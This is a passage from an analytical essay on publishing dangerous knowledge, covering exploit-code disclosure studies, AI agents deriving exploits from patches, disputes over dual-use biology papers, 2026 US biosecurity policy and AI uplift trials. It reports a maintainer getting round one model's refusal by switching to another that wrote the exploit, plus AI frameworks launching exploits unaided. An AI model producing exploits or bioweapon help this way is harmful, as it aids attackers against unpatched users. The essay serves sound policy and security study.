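An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose criminals will attack half of 100 attractive flaws and 1% of 900 dull ones, whether or not researchers publish exploit code. Researchers publish code for 80 of the attractive flaws and 90 of the dull ones. Criminals attack about 24% of the flaws with published code and about 2.2% of the others. Flaws with code look about eleven times as dangerous, although publishing the code had no effect.

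Two other things can exaggerate the effect. Researchers sometimes write a proof of concept because attacks have already begun. Security companies also use published code to improve their detection, so their records may start to include attacks they had been missing. On the other hand, researchers may hold back code for the flaws that worry them most, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

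### What happened to attacks after disclosure

Following the same flaw over time removes part of the problem, because the flaw is about as attractive the day after disclosure as it was the day before. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) did this in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, using records from 14 decoy computers covering nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random and classified each one, week by week, as secret, published without a patch, or patched. The flaws that stayed secret served as a comparison group.

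They had no firm prediction about whether disclosure would increase attacks. Disclosure tells more attackers about a flaw and makes an exploit easier to develop, but it also warns owners, who may protect themselves and so make attacks less worthwhile.

In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw that had no patch added about 0.74 attacks per decoy per day, while publishing a flaw together with its patch added about 0.25. In both cases, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. The other calculations also showed more attacks after publication, though the size of the increase varied a lot.

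Their results for patches varied more with the method of calculation. Releasing a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks in the simplest comparison, increased them in a second calculation, and reduced them again once they accounted for the time since publication. The data were limited because attackers had tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws. The decoys recorded only attempts, so the study can't show how many attacks would have succeeded against real computers.

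Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, reported a far larger effect, summarising work they had presented the year before. They used Symantec's records from 11 million real computers, including the history of about 300 million downloaded files. Once Symantec had identified a file as an exploit for a particular flaw, they could look up when the file had first appeared on any of these computers. If that was before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

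They found 18 flaws that attackers had used in this way, 11 of which nobody had recognised as zero-days. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers during that time. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

Somebody had a working exploit for each of these flaws all along, so the growth can't be due to the invention of a new attack. Bilge and Dumitras thought malware developers had reused exploits that had already worked. The original attackers may also have contributed to the growth. A group with a secret exploit has good reason to use it sparingly, because each attack risks revealing it, but no longer has that reason once the flaw is public.

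The factor of 100,000 is the top of the range, and the 18 flaws were not typical, because attackers had already considered all of them worth using. Most disclosed flaws never interest attackers, so publishing them cannot multiply attacks in the same way.

Neither study isolates the effect of publishing more detail about a flaw that will become public anyway. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, came closer by comparing flaws that were fully disclosed with flaws whose disclosure was more limited. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the risk of a first attack on any given day was higher. But the total volume of attacks did not change, according to a seminar summary from Temple University. Attackers concentrated their activity earlier in the flaw's life and lost interest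 sooner.

This finding may be compatible with Bilge and Dumitras's, because the two studies compared different things. Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks on a flaw when only a few attackers knew about it with attacks on the same flaw after it became public. Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that all became public but were disclosed in different ways. Disclosure could well multiply attacks enormously while its form mainly affects their timing. The finding is harder to reconcile with that of Arora and colleagues, who found more attacks after a flaw was disclosed without a patch than after one was disclosed with a patch. However, they counted daily attacks over a few weeks, so they may have seen the early burst without the later decline that offset it.

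The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a flaw. In the first week, when 80% of systems lack the fix, 800 would succeed, compared with 300 two months later, when 30% lack it. Full disclosure might still reduce harm in the long run if it pushed vendors to produce fixes sooner, as its supporters have always said it does.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure made more difference when people were reporting many flaws. This is plausible, because defenders with many patches to apply take longer to get to each one. This effect may matter more now than in 2015, because the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled during 2026.

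Full disclosure can make a description of the flaw and working code public before a patch exists. Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison doesn't show whether the description, the code or the lack of a patch sped up the attacks. The flaws also weren't randomly assigned to a kind of disclosure, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Tracing copied code

Investigators sometimes don't need statistics because they find a researcher's code inside a criminal's product. In May 2016 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Internet Explorer that attackers had already used against people in South Korea. Researchers at the security firm Theori then wrote a proof of concept for it and put it on GitHub. The developers of Neutrino, by then the leading exploit kit, added the code to their kit. Security Intelligence cited a report that their version was "identical to the GitHub exploit" except for a few lines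 at the beginning.

There is little doubt that Neutrino's developers copied Theori's code, but it is less clear how much difference the code made, because they might have written or bought an exploit later. They were charging $7,000 a month, so they certainly had the money. But the kits in Allodi's sample typically added an exploit 294 days after the flaw became public, whereas Neutrino's customers had this one within months of the fix. Theori's code may have saved the developers most of a year, during which many owners would have installed the patch.

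Neutrino was not unusual. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) describes an examination of 18 exploits used in the 20 leading kits by Dan Guido, who ran the security firm Trail of Bits. The kits' developers had invented none of the exploits. Guido traced the crucial code in each one to a security researcher's publication, a security company's blog post or an attack that somebody else had developed for espionage.

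Kit developers could still have found exploits to sell if researchers had kept quiet. HD Moore, who created Metasploit, pointed out that only about five years earlier the developers of the big kits had competed to have exploits that nobody else had. They had stopped because they no longer needed to, and with less free material they might have started again. Their products would probably have been worse, however. Guido considered most of the exploits in the kits unreliable and poorly written, and thought the kits got really good ones only when sophisticated espionage groups had in effect supplied them, which would still have happened if researchers had kept quiet.

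Other people quoted in the article defended publication. Darren Meyer of the security company Veracode argued that several people often discover a flaw independently, so suppressing one researcher's work may just give more time to a criminal who has found the same flaw. Brian Gorenc, who managed a programme that bought flaws from researchers, thought that the kits' reliance on public exploits made them predictable and easier for companies to defend against. That helps a company that follows new exploits closely, but it is less use to somebody at home with an old browser, who was the kits' usual victim.

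### Litvak's map of borrowed tools

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, looked for copying on a larger scale. Litvak wrote that people had argued about offensive security tools for years with very little evidence for either side. To provide evidence, Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, made a public map of which attackers had used which open-source tools.

Litvak's software turned each tool's source code into the many forms it could take in a finished program, then searched for those forms in malware that other investigators had linked to known groups. The Daily Swig (2020) reported that the search covered 80 projects and that Litvak added 29 more tools from security companies' published reports. Groups at every skill level used them, from ransomware gangs to government agencies. The most popular tools included programs for controlling a computer remotely, such as Empire, whose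 updates had exasperated Bejtlich.

The least skilled groups pasted code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. More capable criminals adapted the tools to their needs. The most sophisticated groups, many of them working for governments, combined public code with their own.

The groups that used public tools also seem to have had different reasons. Litvak thought criminal gangs used them to stretch limited resources, which is Bejtlich's argument about cost. Turla, a sophisticated group, had for two years used Metasploit for its first attempts on a target, though it could presumably have written its own tool. Metasploit helped Turla avoid exposure more than it saved it money, because a failed attempt left only traces of a program that thousands of people use.

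The map doesn't show what any of these groups would have done without the tools, so it can't show how many attacks the tools caused. It counts connections between groups and tools, and a group that used a tool once counts the same as one that used it 10,000 times. It includes only malware that somebody caught and attributed. Public tools are easier to recognise than private ones, which may make them look more common than they are.

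It also does not measure the benefits, though Litvak gave an example of one. By searching for a public component, Intezer had found many samples of malware by the Lazarus group that almost no security product was detecting. Litvak remained undecided about publication in general, but had doubts about tools that provide everything an intruder needs in one package.

### A patch is also a disclosure

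Even if researchers published no exploit code, vendors would still have to publish fixes. A fix changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was. Attackers can then exploit it on machines that don't yet have the fix.

Arora and colleagues found signs of this in their decoy data. On average, the first attack came 40 days after disclosure if the flaw had no patch, and 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time. They concluded that patches give attackers information that helps them develop exploits faster. The flaws in the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the direction of the difference is surprising, since one might expect attackers to hurry while no fix exists.

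Comparing a program before and after a patch used to take an expert a lot of work, which gave people some time to install the patch. By 2008 David Brumley and colleagues had shown that software could produce some exploits automatically from patches. Their work was an early warning that automation could remove this delay, because the delay depended on how much expert work was needed.

AI agents now do this kind of work for anyone who can run them, which changes the case for and against publishing a proof of concept. If an attacker can get an exploit from the patch for a few dollars, published code saves them very little, and the "already available" argument becomes stronger. In Anthropic's tests, for example, GLM-5.3 produced an exploit for one published flaw for about $20. But it failed in most of its attempts on known flaws in Chrome. A working proof of concept may be as useful to attackers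 as ever for flaws that the models can't exploit.

### Finding a flaw from a rumour

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that attackers may not even need to wait for a patch's release. Volunteers who maintain open-source software often discuss proposed fixes in public. According to Willison (2026), Madhavapeddy considered it normal to discuss a fix for a few days and release it within a week or two. This time, his website received probes for the flaw within about ten minutes of the fix being posted for discussion. He inferred that automated programs were monitoring public code.

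Madhavapeddy also reported, in a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), that his own AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could therefore have used it well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed it.

This is one person's account of one flaw, and the probes are the weaker part of it. Automated scanners test public websites all the time, so some of the traffic might have arrived anyway, and a probe is not a successful attack. Madhavapeddy also had advantages over an outsider, because he knew the software well and was certain there was a flaw to find. An attacker following rumours would waste searches on false ones, but that may not be much of an obstacle if searches are cheap. If a search costs $20 and one rumour in ten is true, the attacker spends $200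 on average for each real flaw.

If the result holds more widely, embargoes become much harder to keep. People preparing a fix have to tell somebody what is wrong, and some information has always leaked. A vague hint used to be fairly harmless because most of the work was in turning it into an exploit. Once an agent does that work, a maintainer who mentions a problem in a certain part of a program may have disclosed almost everything an attacker needs.

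According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy concluded that patches and releases need to be faster. Small projects may struggle to do this. Willison quoted Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. Craig-Wood had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month. About three-quarters of them contained something worth looking into. He used AI to help sort the reports and write fixes, but they still took a huge amount of time.

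### How quickly attackers move

The figures on timing support the same conclusion, but they are easy to misread. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes a yearly report based on the break-ins it investigates. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the average time between a patch and the first known attack: 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch.

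A few long-running secret attacks can pull the average down a long way, so an average of −7 days does not mean that attackers typically strike a week before the patch. If they attack four flaws ten days after the patch and a fifth 75 days before it, the average is −7. The average would also fall if investigators got better at finding old attacks.

Still, attackers often do not wait for public code. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days. Of 39 flaws linked to ransomware in 2025, criminals had used more than half before a patch existed, according to data from the company VulnCheck. About a third of the 39 still had no public or commercial exploit code in January 2026, so publishing code cannot have started those attacks.

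Published exploit code can still bring in more attackers after exploitation has begun. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch in July 2025, and three more did afterwards. It is unknown whether the later groups learned from the patch, from published code or from the earlier attacks.

AI does not explain most of the fall since 2018, because the average had already dropped below zero by 2024. Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

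More recent figures measure the time to exploitation from disclosure instead of from the patch. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reported an average of three days for 43 serious flaws that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. In CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), attacks on 36% of 332 exploited flaws began within a day of publication, and on 85% within 30 days. Bilge and Dumitras found a 30-day share of 42% for flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011. They studied files on personal computers, while CrowdSec monitors servers, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large.

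All of these figures leave out the flaws that nobody attacks, which are nearly all of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. The difficulty for an owner is telling which few new flaws will become emergencies, and hearing that attacks begin within three days might make every flaw seem like one.

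The number of exploited flaws is nevertheless rising. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 17.6 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 10.6 a month. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to eleven. If Google's totals include zero-days, the remaining flaws, which attackers first used after a patch, rose much faster, from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, though zero-days were still the majority in 2026.

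In *Google* (Greig, 2026), the researchers said only that it was "possible" that attackers were using AI to analyse patches, announcements and proofs of concept. A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that attackers had many more published flaws to choose from, since monthly disclosures went from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google's figures also count flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw used against one company counts as much as one used against 10,000.

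More direct evidence came by November, when Google reported an AI framework that exploited patched flaws with no human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Rapid7 was more sceptical about how common this is. Only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter mentioned AI as a working part of an attack, and Christiaan Beek, who runs its intelligence team, told Pogorelec that the explosion was in finding flaws, not in exploiting them. The 8% figure probably understates the use of AI in exploit development, because investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit.

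## Is skill the barrier once a method is printed? Disputes over biology papers

Anyone who downloads a working exploit can run it, but using a method from a biology paper requires repeating the work in a laboratory, with living material that may not behave as the paper describes. Defenders of sensitive papers can therefore argue that even a fully published method is no use to people who lack the skill.

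Editors have more often argued that the knowledge was already public and that publishing it helps defenders. The weight they gave each argument has varied a lot from paper to paper.

### The milk paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, modelled a hypothetical terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. They did no laboratory work. Their paper estimated the damage and compared ways of preventing it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 May, according to BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper gets online*.

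The US Department of Health and Human Services objected, and an official there named Simonson wrote that the paper contained "very detailed information on vulnerability nodes" in the supply chain and that publishing it could seriously harm public health and national security (HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*). The journal held the paper back for four weeks at the department's request, then published it on 28 June without substantive changes (The Scientist's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*).

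Bruce Alberts, the president of the Academy, explained the decision in an editorial. He wrote that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about how much toxin to use, and that the journal could find no other information in it that would matter to a terrorist and was not "already immediately available" to anyone with web access (Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*).

The main disagreement was over whether the knowledge was public, and Alberts and Simonson may have been talking about different things. Each fact in the paper could have been online even if the combined picture of the weak points was not. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction between scattered court records and a rap sheet. It is also awkward for a journal of original research to argue that a paper contains nothing new. The best reading of Alberts's reply is that the new part, the comparison of safeguards,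 was useful only to defenders. This is plausible, although such a comparison also has to describe what happens without the safeguards.

Alberts also cited the benefit to defenders. In the editorial, quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he wrote that there was "everything to be gained by alerting the public and state governments", who could press dairies to follow voluntary federal guidelines on pasteurisation. Wein thought the threat could be eliminated for about a cent per half-gallon. But dairies had changed their processes since 2001, and Wein accepted that the original death toll estimates might therefore be too high. If so, the paper exposed a smaller weakness than the department feared, and there was also less to gain from alerting the public and state governments.

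Other critics thought Wein had exaggerated what terrorists could do. Before the paper came out, he had argued in the *New York Times* that a single terrorist could carry out the attack using an online manual. A response on the Federation of American Scientists website called this "flawed in its understanding of terrorist capabilities". As reported, neither Simonson's objection nor Alberts's reply discussed whether terrorists were capable of the attack, although doubts about that would have been a stronger defence of the paper than the claim that everything in it was online.

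After publication, a spokesman for the department complained that if the consequences were dire, the department and not the Academy would have to deal with them. With most releases, including Firesheep and ARTEX, someone other than the publisher likewise has to deal with the consequences. Nobody appears to have attempted such an attack either before 2005 or in the 21 years since, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence about the paper's effect.

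### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed many of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from one person to another. In 2011 two teams submitted papers on changes that let the virus spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin.

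The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn and recommended that the journals leave out the details. More than 20 of its members explained that, in their view, the serious damage full publication could do outweighed its benefits (The Scientist's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*).

The "already available" argument was weak here because the results were new. The board was also worried about people who meant no harm. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that it feared other laboratories would start similar research once the details were out, and that one of them might let a virus escape. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year. Two laboratories then have a combined chance of about 1 in 500, and 20 have about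 1 in 50. The need for skill does not protect against this danger, because skilled people would be doing the work.

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board met again to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision (NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012)).

The board now thought the papers did not appear to contain information that would "immediately enable misuse" (quoted by KFF). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, listed what had informed the change: new and clarified information in the manuscripts, the views of more influenza experts, unpublished epidemiological data, and security information (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012)). Outsiders could not check the last two. *Nature* published Kawaoka's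 paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The reversal is weaker evidence that the first recommendation was an overreaction than people often suggest, because the board was judging different texts with different information, and a third of those voting still opposed publishing one of the papers. The dispute had been about whether anybody could use the results for harm and how much the results would help people prepare for a pandemic. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board supported free communication of research unless the risks were both significant and immediate. Under that fairly demanding test for harmful use, a result that only a few laboratories can use today could usually be published, even if many more could use it in ten years.

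Redaction could not have hidden the fact that the work could be done. When the board first explained itself publicly, in January 2012, the details were still secret, but it was already widely known that two teams had succeeded.

### The horsepox paper

On 19 January 2018, a University of Alberta team led by the virologist David Evans reported in *PLOS One* that it had assembled horsepox from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is harmless to people, and nobody has seen it in nature for decades, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before health workers eradicated it in 1980.

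*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* noted that nobody disputes the experiment itself was physically harmless. Critics objected that the experiment made it easier for others to re-create smallpox, and several wrote to journals to urge them not to publish, according to MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*.

*PLOS One* sent the paper to a committee of editors and outside experts, who unanimously supported publication. They concluded that the paper "did not provide new information specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus" and used methods already known from work on other viruses. They also thought the benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks.

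Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) disputed all of this. It argued that the work was novel because the team had solved several problems that had not come up in earlier work on much smaller viruses, and that the solutions would also apply to smallpox. The committee's statement depends heavily on the word "specifically". A horsepox paper does not specifically enable anyone to make smallpox, but Evans had told the World Health Organization that the work was "a stark demonstration" that the same could be done with smallpox.

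Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, called horsepox the largest virus anyone had assembled and wrote that "no viral pathogen is likely beyond the reach of synthetic biology". They presented this as something the public needed to know. The paper is hard to defend as both an important warning and a routine use of known methods, just as it was hard to argue that Firesheep changed nothing and would also force websites to act.

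A successful demonstration can help imitators by giving them a method to follow, which lowers their costs, and by removing their doubt about whether the project is possible. The second effect can be large on its own. Suppose a project costs $1 million and a group thinks it has a 10% chance of working. The group should go ahead only if success is worth more than $10 million to it. If somebody else's success raises its estimate to 50%, the threshold falls to $2 million, even though the group has learned nothing about how to do the work.

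News of the experiment came out in 2017, so most of the doubt about whether it could work had gone before the paper appeared in January 2018. The journal could still affect how much effort it would take to repeat the experiment. Critics of the demonstration were objecting to the experiment and its announcement, which the *PLOS One* committee could not undo.

The claimed benefit to defenders was the weakest part of the case for publication. The US government already had a safer smallpox vaccine than the one that had caused heart problems in 2002 and 2003, and had just signed a contract worth up to $532 million for as many as 132 million more doses. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, told CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* that the authors were "trying to solve a problem that doesn't exist". Koblentz was probably right about the vaccine. (The same stockpile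 would also limit the harm from a smallpox attack in the United States, though not in countries without one.)

DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall argued in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work was technically challenging and would remain so after publication, which limited misuse by "some types of nefarious actors". The committee's statement did not include this argument about skill. The limit presumably does not apply to a well-equipped state laboratory.

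Other journals had rejected the paper, partly over biosecurity, but it was still published because authors can keep submitting until a journal accepts. If ten journals each have a 20% chance of accepting a paper, and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, raised the same problem about scientists: if one in 100 does research that should be left alone, the restraint of the other 99 may not matter. A journal that accepts a paper after others have refused it can't fairly say that the paper would have appeared anyway, because without that journal it might not have.

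### What a written method leaves out

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that a written method does not convey. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study weapons programmes, have argued that it explains much of the gap between what the scientific literature seems to make possible and what states and terrorists have managed to do.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared large state programmes with smaller ones and with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Aum had plenty of money, members with scientific training and access to the published literature, but its attempts to spread disease in the early 1990s failed. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people, used a chemical weapon.

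The Soviet Union had far greater resources and did produce biological weapons, but it also found that written instructions were not enough. When it set up production at a new site in Kazakhstan, it had to send experienced staff from older sites along with the documents, and the work still took years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concluded that the skill belonged to groups who had worked together, more than to any individual or manual. Secrecy makes such groups hard to build, especially for a terrorist cell, because it keeps apart people who would otherwise learn from each other.

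Vogel reached a similar view by studying peaceful science in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). Vogel interviewed scientists connected with the 2002 synthesis of poliovirus, which many people had taken as a sign that anyone could soon make a virus from published information. Part of the work looked routine on paper but depended on skills that members of the laboratory had taught each other, and trained scientists elsewhere had struggled with it.

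This evidence explains well why publication has not led to a wave of attacks, but it comes from a few cases, each with several possible explanations. Aum's leaders were impatient and erratic, and a calmer group with the same literature might have done better. The studies also mostly cover people who lacked the skill. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a US Army scientist with long experience of the bacterium. Someone with that experience would not have been held back by a lack of tacit knowledge or of published papers.

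If skill is the bottleneck, a new paper does little for a novice, who still cannot do the work, or for a specialist, who already knows what it contains. It most helps people in between, such as a trained scientist from a neighbouring field who would otherwise have spent months working out the method. Critics of the horsepox paper worried mainly about these readers, so failures by amateurs do little to address their concern.

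### Buying the skill

The main counter-argument is that laboratory skill is increasingly for sale. Manufacturers sell kits that replace procedures scientists once had to learn, contract laboratories do whole stages of a project, and machines do work that used to require manual skill. In much the same way, exploit kits let criminals who could not write exploits use ones written by others.

The horsepox team bought part of its work this way. According to ContagionLive's *Orthopoxvirus Synthesis*, it used mail-ordered DNA, $100,000 and several months of work. Making that DNA would once have been a major project in itself. But a beginner could not expect to pay the same $100,000, because the team's leader had studied this family of viruses for many years and the figure excludes the cost of acquiring that experience.

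Companies also tend to sell kits and services for the skills that many honest customers want. Thousands of laboratories need DNA, so firms compete to make it cheaply. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for skills specific to weapons, and there is no known biological counterpart to the Russian market where Allodi found exploit kits for rent. Kits and services may therefore make the ordinary steps easy while leaving the hardest ones as hard as before. As with the three-step attack that cost 1,000, this would save an attacker little unless one of the ordinary steps accounted for most of the cost.

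When a skill becomes a product, the supplier can ask what the work is for and refuse the sale. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how, after the poliovirus synthesis of 2002, companies began to check orders for dangerous sequences and to check who was placing them. By 13 July 2027, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, under guidance that NIH issued on 13 November 2026 (Harvard Medical School, *Immediate*, 2026). In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI points out that the policy leaves out buyers without federal money, and asks Congress to cover them. This gap is serious because the buyers who most need checking are unlikely to hold a federal grant.

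The counter-argument is strongest over long periods, because a paper stays public while the skill needed to use it becomes easier to buy. Suppose 100 groups could use a certain paper when it appears, and the number doubles every five years. After 20 years, 1,600 groups could use it. A board that considers only immediate misuse counts only the first 100. AI may shorten the period by supplying some of the advice an expert would give, and researchers have begun to test this in trials.

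### US policy on publication in 2026

American policy leaves the decision to publish largely to journals. In February 2003 a group of 32 editors called on their colleagues to set up reviews for papers that might help people develop biological weapons, Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. Publishers have since written this into their rules. Palgrave, for example, states in its *Editorial Policies* that it will decline a paper if the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit, and may retract or remove one already published.

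The government has mainly tried to control the research. In 2012, the day before the NSABB reversed itself, the government announced a policy requiring federal agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Such a list is easy to apply but misses anything not on it. Pandora Report's *Policy case study synthesis of horsepox virus 2018* (2024) found that US biosecurity policies, followed exactly as written, would not have applied to the horsepox work, though ordinary safety reviews probably would have.

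On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the earlier policies with a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or re-creating an extinct one. To meet the definition, the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

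The policy's demands on publication are much lighter. Journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure for papers on research that might meet the definition, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. Scientists whose projects need special approval must have a plan for limiting the risk, which can include telling publishers about the work before submitting a paper. The policy is firmer in directing institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. But ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, says the policy is not intended to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

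The disputed papers would fare differently under these rules. Wein and Liu's model would fall outside the ban, which exempts purely computational work unless it involves a country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The bird flu experiments probably could not get federal money today, because they made a dangerous virus more transmissible. The horsepox case is less clear, because the virus was extinct, as far as anybody knew, but harmless to people. However, the policy's definition of negative consequences "could include an information hazard", so an experiment might be ineligible because of what others could learn from it, even if nothing in the laboratory was ever dangerous.

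The ban would not have stopped the actual horsepox experiment, because Tonix, a New York drug company, paid for it and it took place in Canada. The ban does not cover privately funded work. Institutions with federal life-science funding must report privately funded work that might meet the definition, while those without any are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. A working group will look into rules for private research, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all of it would require a new law.

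Critics object to the breadth of the ban as well as its gaps. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down some of these broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund. For example, research has the "potential" for a prohibited outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which one reviewer could read as 2% and another as 20%.

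Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to explain how they would apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH's own requirements were ready. Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes, which includes notices up to 16 November, still showed those requirements as outstanding.

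## Trials of how much AI helps people without the skill

If most people cannot use a published method because they lack the skill, the effect of AI depends on how much of that skill it can replace. Researchers try to measure this in uplift trials, where uplift is how much better people perform a task with a tool than without it. They recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to work with or without AI, give both groups the same task and score the results. The assignment is random because people who choose to use AI might already be more able or determined than the rest.

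The control group, which works without AI, can normally still use the internet, so a trial can test the "already available" argument. If AI only repeats what is online, and anyone who wants the material can find it, the two groups should do about equally well. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the design of its own trials, saying that AI should be compared with "the most easily accessible alternative".

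Even a perfect trial would measure only part of the risk, because it can show whether more people could do something but not whether any of them would want to. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

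### Trials on paper and on screen

In the first trials, people wrote plans. For a study published in January 2024, the research institute RAND recruited 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack, as Walsh (2024) described. Every team could use the internet, and in each of four scenarios one team also had a chatbot and another had a different one. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. Walsh quoted a stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk", and thought it might overstate the results because the teams had only made plans. The comparison was also very small, with one team per chatbot in each scenario, so a single unusually good team could hide an effect of AI or make one appear where there was none.

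The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a test of GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It found "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. On a ten-point scale, the experts gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25.

Anthropic's trials in 2025 gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people, some with only basic internet access and others that also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte marked the plans. Anthropic, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, reported that people with Claude 4 models got "much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. But the groups were small, and in a group of eight, one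 person who scores 80 instead of 40 raises the average by five points. A plan with a higher score also may not work. In an earlier round that year, even the best plan contained errors that would have made it fail.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used harder questions and gave people much longer, up to 13 hours for the biggest tasks. All the participants were novices in biology. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 had scientific training and programming experience and typically did one task each. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

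On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, novices with AI did better than the experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this does not show that a novice with AI does as well as an expert with AI. The models often did better alone than novices did with AI. On one set, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. Many novices tried to check the models' answers, but they could not always tell which ones to trust.

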